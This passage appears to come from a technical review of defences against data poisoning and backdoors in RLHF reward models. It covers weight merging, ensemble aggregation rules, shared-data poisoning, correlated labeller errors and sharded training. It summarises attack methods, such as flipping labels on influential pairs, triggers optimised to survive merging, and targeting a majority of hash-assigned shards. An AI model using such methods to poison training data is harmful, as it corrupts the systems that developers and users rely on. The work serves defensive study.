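The straight-line approximation ignores that layers multiply each other's effects. Ramé and colleagues argue that this multiplication makes merging suppress a feature learned in only some runs more strongly than score averaging does. In their simplified network, the first layer selects features and the second weights them. If each run learns feature j with probability p_j, then with very many runs the feature has weight p_j in the average score and p_j² in the merged model, because merging scales it down by p_j in each layer.

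If m of k ensemble members learn the feature, averaging the scores weights it by m/k, and averaging the parameters weights it by (m/k)². Suppose four clean members have u = v = 0 for praise, and one corrupted member has u = 1 and v = 3. Averaging the scores adds 0.6. Averaging the parameters gives u = 0.2 and v = 0.6, so the merged model adds 0.12. At β = 0.1, that multiplies the target's odds by 3.3, compared with about 400 for score averaging. The relative advantage narrows as more members are corrupted. With three corrupted members, the merged model adds 1.08 and score averaging adds 1.8. With all five corrupted, both methods add the full 3 points.

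The argument assumes that features don't overlap, that inputs contain little noise, and that the second layer is the best fit that unlimited data would give. It also assumes that each run either learns to detect a feature or misses it entirely, which is doubtful for many kinds of poison. A pretrained language model can probably already recognise praise for a brand, or a trigger word such as "SUDO". Every member then has u = 1 from the start, and the poison only has to change v in one of them. The averages are u = 1 and v = 0.6, so the merged model adds 0.6 and loses the extra protection.

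Ramé and colleagues extend the formula to p_j^L for a network with L layers. Under this formula, a feature present in only one of two merged 12-layer models would keep 1/4096 of its strength. But backdoors often survived in the experiments described below, which merged pairs of this kind, so the formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

By the same reasoning, merging should keep whatever all the runs learn. WARM's runs share preference data, so this could include a planted pattern. Merging can also discard something useful. If only one clean member in five learned to detect a wrong dose in a medical answer, 4% of that signal would remain under the two-layer formula.

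### WARM's test with swapped labels

Ramé and colleagues tested label corruption on summaries of Reddit posts. A large language model, PaLM-L, chose the better summary in each training pair, and the team then swapped the labels in 25% of the pairs. They compared averaging the weights of two reward models with averaging the same models' scores.

The merged model reproduced fewer of the swapped labels. It was slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training pairs, about as accurate or better on held-out pairs of the same kind, and more accurate on summaries from other language models. The differences were small. For the pair of models plotted in detail, both methods still reproduced roughly 45% to 49% of the swapped labels, and accuracy on the summaries from other language models varied by only about one percentage point.

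The gains were clearer when the reward models were used to select outputs or train a model. With 25% of labels swapped, merging two reward models gave better results than averaging their scores, both in best-of-n selection and in reinforcement learning, as judged by a larger reward model. Merging six did better still. The team didn't test score averaging with more than two models because of the compute required, so the result for six doesn't compare the methods at equal size.

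WARM's best-known result, also from 2024, used uncorrupted training labels. A policy trained with six merged reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with the best single reward model. PaLM-L judged the comparisons and had also labelled the training data, so this kind of evaluation would miss poison that came from the labeller. Merging ten models delayed overoptimization but didn't raise the best quality reached, possibly because the four extra models were less accurate.

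Every member was trained on the same swapped labels, as in Coste and colleagues' noise experiments, so the test is weak evidence about targeted poisoning or a single tampered member.

### Merging as backdoor removal

Experiments on backdoored classifiers are closer to the case where one of the averaged models has been tampered with. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) trained text classifiers to label film reviews as positive or negative. They poisoned 20% of the training data so that a trigger would make the classifier answer "negative". They trained five such models, each with a different kind of trigger, and merged them with clean models and with each other by averaging their weights.

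The table gives the attack success rate, the share of triggered reviews that receive the attacker's label. The last column gives the rate at which a clean model makes the same mistake, which is roughly the lowest rate that merging could reach.

| Trigger | Before merging | Merged with one clean model | Five backdoored and one clean | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0% | 59.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
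| Inserted sentence | 100.0% | 34.7% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Sentence structure | 95.7% | 38.5% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Synonyms | 97.9% | 66.1% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| Words linked to the target label | 81.5% | 58.0% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

The six-model merge remained about 93% accurate on ordinary reviews. Leaving out the clean model made little difference, with attack success rates between 4.0% and 48.6%. Each of the five backdoored models is effectively clean for the other four triggers, so each backdoor was still in only one model. The results would presumably be much worse if several models shared a trigger.

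In two other tests, merging a backdoored model with a single clean one did not reliably remove the backdoor. In the first, the backdoored model was trained for nine epochs (passes through the data) and the clean model for three. The merged model kept an attack success rate of 67.3%, well above the rates for the other combinations of training length. In the second, the clean models were trained on reviews from different sources. Merging in one model trained on IMDB film reviews left the rare-word attack with a 99.5% success rate, but adding two more, trained on Yelp and Amazon reviews, lowered it to 13.1%.

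These success rates also overstate how much protection a reward model would get, because a classifier's label changes only when its score crosses a threshold. Suppose five clean members score a triggered review at +4, a backdoored member scores it at −6, and any score above zero is labeled positive. The average is 2.33, so the label stays positive and the attack counts as a failure, even though the trigger lowered the score by 1.67. If these scores were rewards, the full drop would affect the policy, and at β = 0.1 it would divide the response's odds by about 17 million. Averaging the scores would have given the same figures, so the classifier results don't show that averaging weights is better.

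### Triggers that survive merging

Pawlak and colleagues merged one backdoored image classifier with nine clean ones trained for the same task. All ten came from CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. After merging, the attack succeeded about 0.2% of the time on one dataset and 0.3% on another when the trigger was a fixed pattern, but 27% and 84% of the time when the pattern was optimised against CLIP itself.

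The optimised pattern exploits a weakness that all ten models inherit from the base model. It worked even when every merged model was clean, so diluting the attacker's contribution doesn't remove the weakness. It is less clear how far this result applies to reward models. CLIP can classify images before any fine-tuning, so an attacker can optimise a pattern directly against its predictions, whereas a pretrained language model has no reward score to attack until someone trains it as a reward model.

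An attacker can also prepare a backdoor to withstand merging. Pawlak and colleagues combined several backdoor vectors and kept only the parameter changes that had the same sign in all of them. This raised the success rate of the fixed pattern to 12% and 29%, and of the optimised pattern to 97% and almost 100%. As a defence, they built their own backdoor with a white square as its trigger and subtracted its vector during merging. This lowered the success rate of the original optimised attack from 84% to 67% on the second dataset but barely affected the strengthened version.

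Merging is a weaker defense against backdoors when the models are trained for different tasks. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, merged six CLIP classifiers, each for a different task, two of them backdoored. Plain weight averaging reduced attack success on the two backdoored tasks only from 99% to 93%, and raised it from 36% to 73% on a digit-recognition task whose own model was clean.

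Yang and colleagues' alternative searches for small input changes that act like a trigger, finds the parameters most sensitive to them, and resets those parameters to the base model's values. It reduced attack success on the two backdoored tasks only to 64%. With plain averaging, adding a clean model for each backdoored task cut average attack success from 54% to about 30%. This suggests that a clean safety model in a reward ensemble is a weak remedy for a poisoned helpfulness model, and that the clean members need to have been trained on the same task as the corrupted one.

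*BadJudge* (2025) studied backdoors in language models that rate other models' answers, which are closer to reward models because they output a score. Poisoning 1% of a judge's training data tripled the ratings it gave. Merging judges reduced the attack's success to nearly 0%. Developers already merge judges to combine the ability to rate single answers with the ability to compare pairs, so some may get this protection without extra work. The result is encouraging for developers who use AI judges to label preference data, but it doesn't measure how a policy would respond to any small change in score that remains.

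### Merged mixture-of-experts reward models

Fu and Xue's reward model, whose win rates against ensembles appeared earlier, applies weight averaging inside one network. They start from an ordinary reward model and replace each feed-forward layer, one of the standard components of a language model, with eight parallel versions called experts. One expert processes every token, and a small router chooses which of the others to use. After training, they merge the experts in each layer:

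merged weights = α · shared expert + Σ g_e · expert e

The shared expert's weight, α, is the same as during training. Each remaining expert's weight, g_e, is based on how much the router uses that expert on a small calibration sample. Of the four values of α tested, 0.5 worked best and 0.9 worst, perhaps because a dominant shared expert leaves little variety to merge.

When four or six routed experts were active during reward training, policies trained on the merged model earned higher reference scores than policies trained on the unmerged version. They also did better than policies trained with WARM, which merged three reward models in this comparison. Fu and Xue caution that neither ensembling nor parameter averaging can prevent reward hacking when the members have similar biases.

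All the experts belong to one model trained on one dataset, so this design has no independently trained clean member. Merging could still weaken a backdoor in one case, where the trigger activates an expert that ordinary text rarely uses and that therefore gets a low weight in the merged model. But the shared expert also trains on the poisoned pairs, and merging leaves its weight unchanged. Fu and Xue did not test the design on poisoned data.

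### Common ancestry and hidden disagreement

Weight averaging requires members with the same architecture and pretrained starting point, so a developer can't merge a reward model built on Gemma with one built on Llama. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles work better when their members come from different pretraining runs, but weight averaging rules out that diversity. A poisoned base model would also pass its flaw to every member.

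The requirement is easier to meet when the developer trains the members. With three labelling vendors, for example, the developer could fine-tune one copy of a trusted base model on each vendor's comparisons and merge the three. To first order, one dishonest vendor would then keep a third of its influence. Ramé and colleagues suggest a similar extension that trains members on data from different groups of labellers.

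A merged model also hides disagreement among the original models, because it returns a single score, and a median or variance penalty needs several. The developer can still keep the original models and occasionally use them to score a sample of the policy's outputs. This takes far less computing than running all of them throughout training, and it could reveal a model that consistently overrates a certain kind of response.

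A developer could also merge reward models in groups. Nine models could become three merged models of three members each, and the policy could train on the median of their scores. A corruption in one member would then affect only one of the three scores, and the median would stay within the range of the other two. The developer would keep three models in memory instead of nine, but the median would be less robust. Two members with the same corruption in different groups could raise it by about a third of what the corruption adds to each member's score, while the median of nine separate scores would stay within the range of the clean scores even with four corrupted members.

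## Poison in data that every member was trained on

If the poison is in preference data that every member learns from, the ensemble may have no clean members to offset the corrupted ones.

### When every member learns the same boost

If all k members learn to add δ to the score of a target response, every aggregation rule raises the combined score by the full δ, as the earlier tables show for five corrupted members out of five. Likewise, if all members learn to lower a response's score by the same amount, the combined score falls by that amount. Centring each member's scores for each prompt doesn't help, because it preserves the target's extra lead over the other candidates, which is the same in every member.

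With δ = 3 and β = 0.1, the shared boost multiplies the target's odds by about ten trillion, whether the developer trains one or fifty reward models on the poisoned data.

Real members would probably learn the boost to different degrees. Suppose five members that would otherwise agree learn boosts of 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4. The table gives the change in the combined score, and the change if the members had instead learned suppressions of the same sizes.

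| Rule | Boost | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Mean or median | +3 | −3 |
| Minimum | +2 | −4 |
| UWO, λ = 0.5 | +2.75 | −3.25 |
| Standard deviation, λ = 1 | +2.29 | −3.71 |

Taking the minimum removes a third of the average boost, but the remaining 2 points still multiply the target's odds by about 500 million. Adding members reduces the minimum boost only slowly. If the learned boosts follow a normal distribution with the same average and spread, the smallest boost averages about 2.2 with five members and about 1.7 with twenty. The larger ensemble would also lower a suppressed response's score further.

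Poisoned data shared by every member can do more damage under a conservative rule than under the mean. Suppose praise for a brand is so rare in the clean data that five members score it 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. An attacker then adds enough poisoned pairs for all five to score it 5. The mean and median rise by 3, UWO at λ = 0.5 by 4, and the minimum by 5. The conservative rules had kept the score low because the members disagreed, and the added pairs remove that disagreement, much as they reduce the uncertainty inside a single model.

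### How reliably reward models learn planted preferences

Attacks published in 2023 and 2024 show that a small share of poisoned pairs is often enough. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) flipped labels to raise or lower the score of one chosen response. The table compares their attack on a language reward model with three other attacks.

| Attack | Year | Reward model and clean data | Poisoned share | Effect on the reward model |
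|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | 2023 | 7B and 13B; about 42,500 pairs | 0.5% | With the trigger, picks the safer reply 40–44% of the time, down from 75% |
| *RLHFPoison* | 2023 | 7B; 330,000 pairs | 5% | Scores the longer answer higher in 50.2% of pairs, up from 41.5% |
| *Best-of-Venom* | 2024 | 3B; 349,000 or 44,000 pairs | 1% or 4.6% | Prefers the planted reply to the original best reply in 80–95% of pairs |
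| Wu and colleagues | 2024 | 7B; 30,000 pairs | 0.3% | Raises or lowers the target as intended, with 100% success |

When trained without poison, Rando and Tramèr's reward model chose the safer reply in 73% of ordinary test pairs. Poisoning 5% of the data lowered that figure to about 30% on prompts with the trigger, close to the 27% that would result if the trigger reversed every choice. The reversed pairs included those on which the model had been most confident. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed about the same even when 10% of the data was poisoned.

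The *Best-of-Venom* reward models learned from comparisons such as planted replies against rejected ones, and generalised to comparisons between planted replies and the original best replies, which were not in their training data. On the smaller dataset, a clean reward model preferred the planted reply in 31% of pairs when the reply praised the target and 14% when it criticised the target. Poisoning raised these figures to 95% and 80%.

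*RLHFPoison* had the smallest effect on the reward model but a clear effect on the policy. The attack starts with pairs in which the safer answer is also the shorter one. It keeps the pairs whose two answers get almost equal scores from a clean reward model, then flips the preference labels on those with the largest difference in length. The reward model's accuracy on safety fell by only one point. The policy's answers grew from 63 to 86 tokens on average, and 73% of them were longer than the clean policy's answers to the same prompts.

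Wu and colleagues flip the labels on pairs in which the losing response closely resembles the target. Their dataset contains many near-identical responses, so about 90 flips were enough. This result comes from a single training run. In five-run experiments on simulated robots, flipping 10% of the labels gave a success rate of about 90% on one task but just over 50% on two others.

The attacker does not know the random seed the developer will use. In one version of the attack, used on smaller models, the attacker works out which labels to flip for several random initialisations and averages the results. The chosen flips therefore work across seeds, which suits an attack on an ensemble whose members differ only in seed.

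### From poisoned scores to a poisoned policy

A poisoned reward model does not always produce a poisoned policy. Rando and Tramèr needed to poison about 5% of the data for their backdoor to survive reinforcement learning, ten times the share that disrupted the reward model. A smaller share was enough when they trained for more epochs or limited the attack to a narrow topic such as murder. They also assumed that the developer reuses the attacker's prompts when training the policy.

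*Best-of-Venom* poisoned the policy in 18 of 24 combinations of dataset, target and tone. With one exception, the attack worked only if the reward model scored the planted reply higher in at least 82.8% of pairs. It worked in every case where the initial fine-tuned policy mentioned the target in the desired tone more than 5.3% of the time. That policy had also been trained on poisoned replies, so an attacker who can poison only the reward model's training data may find it harder to promote an unusual target. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues (2025), which found that misleading a learner may require adding many poisoned pairs.

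Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, removes some of this resistance. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a clean policy and used it to choose influential pairs, then flipped the labels on those pairs and added a trigger. With 0.5% of the pairs poisoned and five passes through the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the policy's triggered replies at 3.42 out of 5, compared with 2.26 when the same number of pairs were chosen at random. The contrast with the results for reinforcement learning suggests that reinforcement learning limits an attack because the policy must find rewarded responses on its own. An ensemble trained on the poisoned pairs would not limit the attack further.

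Some training doesn't use preference labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that when the algorithm group relative policy optimization uses rules to check answers, someone who poisons preference data has nothing to corrupt. This works for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result, but it doesn't help with judgements about tone or harm.

### Why accuracy tests miss the damage

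Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly swapped labels in a public preference dataset, at rates from 0% to 50%, and trained an 86-million-parameter reward model with five seeds and a 2-billion-parameter one with three. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. Accuracy changed much less, falling by only 0.9 points with 10% of the labels swapped. The smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61% until more than 30% were swapped.

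Wu then used the corrupted models to select the best of up to 64 responses. At 50% corruption, where the labels carry no information, selection was no better than choosing at random. The corrupted model's scores for the selected responses still rose as the number of candidates grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen apparent progress.

The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. *RLHFPoison* also flips pairs with similar scores, to keep its effect on safety small, and it succeeded at a 5% poisoning rate. Wu's result suggests that a much larger attack of this kind would do obvious harm.

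Wu could still detect the swaps, even at 10% corruption, with a statistical test that compares groups of models trained with different seeds. A developer with an ensemble already has one such group, but would need another trained on trusted data to compare it with.

Poisoning may also leave traces in a reward model's activations. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break these activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Inputs that reversed the reward model's preference, including ones with the trigger "SUDO", activated a distinct set of features. The difference was almost invisible in the raw activations, which suggests that a coverage penalty computed from them might miss it. The paper's detector learns from examples of preference-reversing inputs, so it would have to generalise to catch a trigger the developer doesn't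 know. *SAFER* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to find preference annotations that are faulty or have an unusually large effect.

### Poison that only some training runs learn

If the dose of poison is between one that every member learns and one that none does, only some members may learn it. The ensemble can then have clean members even though all of them were trained on the same data.

Suppose five ensemble members each learn the poison independently with probability p and otherwise agree. Poison that boosts a reward raises the minimum only if all five members learn it, which has probability p⁵. Poison that suppresses a reward lowers the minimum if at least one member learns it, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)⁵. Either kind changes the median if at least three members learn it.

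| Chance that one run learns it | Boost passes the minimum | Suppression passes the minimum | Either passes the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.41 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.99999 | 0.99 |

A suppressing poison that would affect only one in ten single reward models therefore has a 41% chance of affecting the minimum of five. With twenty members, that chance rises to 88%. A larger ensemble protects better against boosts. If p = 0.9, a boost passes the minimum of twenty members only 12% of the time.

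The mean changes by pδ on average. For p = 0.5 and δ = 3, that is 1.5 points in either direction. Under UWO at λ = 0.5, a boost raises the aggregate reward by 0.6 on average, and a suppression lowers it by 2.4 on average.

However, members trained on identical data are probably not independent. They see the same poisoned pairs and usually share a base model and settings, so an attack strong enough for one run is probably strong enough for the others. Suppose half of all attacks of a given size have p = 0.95 and the other half have p = 0.05. The average is still 0.5, but the correlation between runs raises the probability that a boost passes the minimum from 0.03 to 0.39, and lowers the probability that a suppression does from 0.97 to 0.61.

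The attacks described above say little about differences between seeds. The spread reported in *Best-of-Venom* is across targets, and Wu and colleagues trained their language reward models only once. Measurements from other kinds of model give a rough idea:

- *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) trained small image classifiers with five seeds each, with 5% of the data poisoned. For three of the four backdoors, success varied by less than 0.5 points. For the fourth, it ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%.
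- *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) varied the number of poisoned examples used to train a low-rank adapter. In a sweep with one seed, the attack almost never succeeded with 10 or fewer examples and always succeeded with 25 or more. The paper notes that one seed cannot distinguish a sharp threshold from a gradual rise with large differences between runs.
- *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) poisoned models that match images with captions. With a small model, the same attack sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

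These results suggest that seeds matter most when there are barely enough poisoned examples for the attack to work. An attacker who can add more will probably exceed that threshold. The developer also cannot count on a larger dataset to dilute the poison. In the 2021 experiments, 300 poisoned examples worked about equally well in a dataset of 50,000 and one of 3 million, while 75 examples became less effective only beyond a million.

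A developer could directly measure how readily ensemble members learn a planted preference by using a harmless one, such as a preference for replies that contain a made-up word. The developer could train several test ensembles with different numbers of planted pairs. This would show how often members trained on the same data differ in whether they learn the preference, and whether they tend to learn it together.

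### Different base models trained on the same data

Uptake of the poison varies much more across base models than across seeds. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned 3% of a public preference dataset so that a trigger would make the trained model mention a chosen name. They tested 21 models, mainly with DPO. For five of these models and two of the names, the table shows how many percentage points the attack added to the rate of mentions.

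| Model | Starbucks | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 94.9 | 4.3 |
| Mistral | 86.1 | 4.2 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 82.9 | 14.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.7 | 3.8 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 2.4 | 2.9 |

If reward models built on these five followed the same pattern, the Starbucks poison would corrupt four members out of five. Taking the minimum would block the boost, but taking the median would pass it in full. The Tesla poison would have little effect on most members. Larger models were not consistently safer. Averaged over four names, the attack added fewer points for the larger Llama 2 model (12 for 13B and 67 for 7B) but more for the larger Qwen 1.5 model (82 for 14B and 37 for 4B).

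Building members from different base models also makes carefully selected poison less efficient. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the most influential pairs for Llama 2 7B had almost no overlap with those for Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B. Between Mistral and Gemma, 22% of the top 0.5% overlapped. An attacker who optimises for one base model may therefore have less effect on members built from the others. The attacker could still poison pairs at random, but would need more of them.

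Preference training also makes different base models more alike. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) studied how adding a short phrase to the start of a prompt changes preferences. Each base model had its own pattern of bias before reward training, but the patterns were similar afterwards. The paper concludes that most of this bias enters during reward training. If planted preferences behave the same way, mixing base models in an ensemble will not reliably keep them out.

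### One base model under every member

The opposite problem is a flaw in the base model itself. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading public reward models to score every word or word fragment in each model's vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Compared with the models built on Gemma, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher and words about love and relationships lower.

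To rule out differences in training, the team trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same data with the same settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then persisted. With another dataset, it seemed to take about 100,000 comparisons to reduce the gap substantially. Reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still had a similar gap, although their training method may have helped preserve it.

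These biases are accidental, but they show that a property of the base model can persist through training on tens of thousands of comparisons. This is compatible with the convergence found for prefixes, because preference data may correct some biases strongly and barely address others. A planted bias would be most likely to survive on a subject that the comparisons rarely cover. If every member started from the same base, they would share the bias, and disagreement between them would not reveal it.

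Christian and colleagues also describe a way to compare two language models before anyone trains a reward model. For each possible next token, with probability p in one model and q in the other, they compute

½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

A token whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.20 scores about 0.31. One that rises from a billionth to a ten-millionth scores almost zero, even though the ratio is larger, because neither model would normally write it. In a test on Gemma fine-tuned to favour ten words about authority, this measure recovered the words better than the alternatives did. A developer could use it to compare a downloaded base model with a trusted copy, but it would probably miss a preference that appears only with a secret trigger.

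Backdoors can survive fine-tuning. *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (2021) planted triggers in the language model BERT by linking each one to a fixed internal representation. After fine-tuning on clean data, most attacks succeeded close to 100% of the time, but the label a trigger produced varied with the random seed.

The same trigger might therefore raise some ensemble members' scores and lower others'. Suppose a trigger in the response changes each of five scores by +3 or −3 at random. The minimum rises only if all five scores rise, which happens about 3% of the time, and otherwise it falls by 3. If three rise and two fall, the mean rises by 0.6, but UWO at λ = 0.5 falls by 3.72. So under a conservative rule, an attacker who controls only the base model could lower a response's score more reliably than raise it. If all members start from the same scoring layer, as they do in WARM, the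 trigger might move their scores in the same direction.

### Shared labellers and public datasets

A developer who uses several AI judges may still get similar mistakes from all of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

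In the second dataset, agreement on errors was 6.6 points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing the judges with stronger ones could therefore make the ensemble's labels less independent.

Kim and colleagues also tested language models as judges. A judge marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, and so overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself. An attacker could exploit this by writing plausible wrong answers that most judges accept. The judges would then favour those answers in the preference data, even though nobody had tampered with them.

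Voting does not remove such shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but it was often outvoted. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found some overlap between the confident errors of GPT-4.1 and three Claude models, though the sample had only 46 questions and the result was not statistically significant.

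When people label the data, the annotation software is a shared component. Wu asked 50 people to choose between AI responses and then, in some cases, showed them the response they had rejected as though they had chosen it. They noticed only 9% of 200 such swaps, and often justified the choice they hadn't made. If an attacker changed labels inside the software, asking annotators to explain their recorded choices might not reveal the change.

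Public datasets can expose unrelated developers to the same poison. Rando and Tramèr, *Best-of-Venom*, Fu and colleagues, Pathmanathan and colleagues, and Wu all used comparisons from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset. This kind of exposure is also growing in image generation. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), which poisons preference pairs for text-to-image models, surveyed 14 popular models. None had explicitly reported using RLHF before May 2025, but every one with a public technical report since August 2025 had used it.

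According to Wu, a scoring bug affected the ratings in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and correcting them changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release. Reward models that different developers had trained on the original ratings would have shared the error, so their agreement would have been no evidence that the ratings were right.

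## Splitting the training data so that poison reaches few members

Shared-data poisoning works against an ensemble because every member trains on the poisoned pairs. A developer can prevent this by splitting the preference data into shards, disjoint parts that each train one model, so that each pair reaches only one member. If the poison then corrupts only a minority of the members, the median works well, as in other cases of partial corruption.

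### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed this defence for image classifiers. It has three steps:

1. A hash function turns each training example into a number, which assigns the example to one of k shards. The number depends only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example never moves another.
2. The developer trains a separate classifier on each shard.
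3. The classifiers vote on the label of a new image, and the label with the most votes wins.

Adding or removing one example changes one shard, and so at most one vote. The method assumes the worst case, in which a single bad example gives the attacker full control of that vote. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two, so a lead of at least 2r + 1 withstands r changed examples. For example, if 21 classifiers vote 14 to 7, the lead is 7 and r can be at most 3. If the attacker switches three votes, the winner is still ahead by 11 to 10, but a fourth would reverse the result.

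Such a proven limit is called a certificate, and it holds for any attack on the training data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this includes backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't also cause errors in classifiers trained without it.

Altering an example counts as two changes, because the altered version may go to a different shard and so affect two votes. If the attacker can only flip labels, the developer can avoid this by ignoring the label when assigning examples to shards. For preference data, the developer could hash the prompt together with the two responses sorted alphabetically, so that a flipped pair stays in the same shard.

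The proof also requires a clean shard to produce exactly the same model whether or not other shards are poisoned. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the data within each shard and fix the random seed. They also corrected an error in earlier code, which scaled the inputs with constants computed from the whole training set. A developer who standardised all reward models with pooled statistics would make the same mistake, because one corrupted member could shift the clean members' scores.

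### From votes to median rewards

Reward models output scores instead of votes, but taking the median gives a similar guarantee. As in the earlier example with five members, the median stays within the range of the clean members' scores as long as the corrupted members are a minority, which for odd k means at most (k − 1)/2. This holds for every response to every prompt, including prompts with a trigger, so the policy never receives a reward outside that range, however long training lasts.

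With 21 shards, this holds for any ten poisoned pairs, and for many more if they all fall in ten shards or fewer. Adding one shard to an odd number doesn't increase the number of corrupted members tolerated, so 20 shards tolerate nine, the same as 19.

The guarantee can be weak because the range of clean scores can be wide. Suppose that, without poisoning, the 21 members' scores for a response are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. An attacker who corrupts three members can raise the median no higher than the 14th-lowest original score, about 0.18 points above the mean. An attacker who corrupts ten can raise it to the highest original score, about 0.94 points above the mean. At β = 0.1, these shifts multiply the target's odds by about 6 and 13,000, respectively.

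A median that stays within the range of the clean members' scores can also rank two responses in the wrong order. Suppose three clean members score a refusal at 1, 2 and 3 and a harmful answer at 0, 1 and 2, so each scores the refusal one point higher. Two corrupted members score the refusal at −10 and the harmful answer at +10. The median is then 1 for the refusal and 2 for the harmful answer, so the harmful answer ranks higher even though both medians lie within the clean range.

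The clean members' different offsets cause this. After centring, every clean member scores the refusal +0.5 and the harmful answer −0.5, and the median scores are the same. Centring matters at least as much for members trained on separate shards as for members trained on the same data.

### Splitting makes the minimum easier to suppress

The minimum has no such guarantee against suppression, because a low score from any one member becomes the ensemble's score. In the certificate's worst case, a single poisoned pair is enough to suppress a response.

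Splitting can also expose the minimum to an attack that would fail on undivided data. Suppose a dataset has 500 pairs about a medicine's side effects, and an attacker flips 200 of the labels. A reward model trained on all of them still learns to prefer replies that mention the side effects, because 300 labels remain honest. Splitting the pairs at random over 20 shards gives each shard about 25. Any one shard then has about a 15% chance of receiving mostly false labels, and there is about a 96% chance that at least one shard does. That shard's model will probably give the honest replies low scores, and the minimum adopts those scores. The median goes wrong only if about half of the shards receive mostly false labels, which is extremely unlikely.

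A developer who splits the data should therefore combine the scores with the median, or with another rule that tolerates low outliers.

### Five hundred poisoned pairs in twenty shards

Certificates cover only a few changed examples, and real attacks are usually larger. To guarantee protection against any 500 poisoned pairs, a developer would need 1,001 shards, which would leave about 100 pairs per model in a dataset of 100,000. With fewer shards, protection depends on how much poison a shard must contain before its model learns the poisoned preference.

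If the developer spreads those 100,000 pairs at random over 20 shards, each shard gets 5,000 pairs, of which about 25 are poisoned. The poisoned share is still 0.5%. If how much a reward model learns from the poison depends on that share, all 20 members learn what a single model would have learned, and the split achieves nothing. If it depends on the number of poisoned examples, 25 may be too few for a member to learn the poison.

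The table shows how many members would learn the poison under two illustrative thresholds, one a share and the other a count.

| Where the 500 pairs go | Poisoned pairs per affected shard | Members that learn if it takes 0.3% of the data | Members that learn if it takes 40 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided data, 20 members | 500 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 shards at random | about 25 | nearly all 20 | 0 |
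| 11 shards chosen by the attacker | about 45 | 11 | 11 |
| One shard | 500 | 1 | 1 |

The third row shows why the assignment should be secret. An attacker who knows the hash function can write pairs that it assigns to a bare majority of the shards, which is enough to control the median. Adding a secret key to the hash prevents attackers who can only submit data from doing this.

Several experiments suggest that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest models saw far more clean text. They found the same pattern in smaller fine-tuning experiments.

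*SilentCall* (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The backdoor made the model call a hidden tool. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed it reliably, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned, and success became common at about 1,000. Above the threshold, extra poison did not make the backdoor stronger. Such a sharp threshold favours splitting, because an attacker who needs 750 examples in each of 11 shards must supply at least 8,250.

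But the threshold varies greatly between attacks. The adapter backdoors in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* needed only 25 examples, about the number that each shard receives here. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) kept the model, clean data, trigger, target behaviour and number of poisoned examples fixed and changed only which examples carried the poison. Across three backdoor settings on an 8-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. A developer therefore can't assume that a threshold measured with randomly chosen poison holds for a careful attacker.

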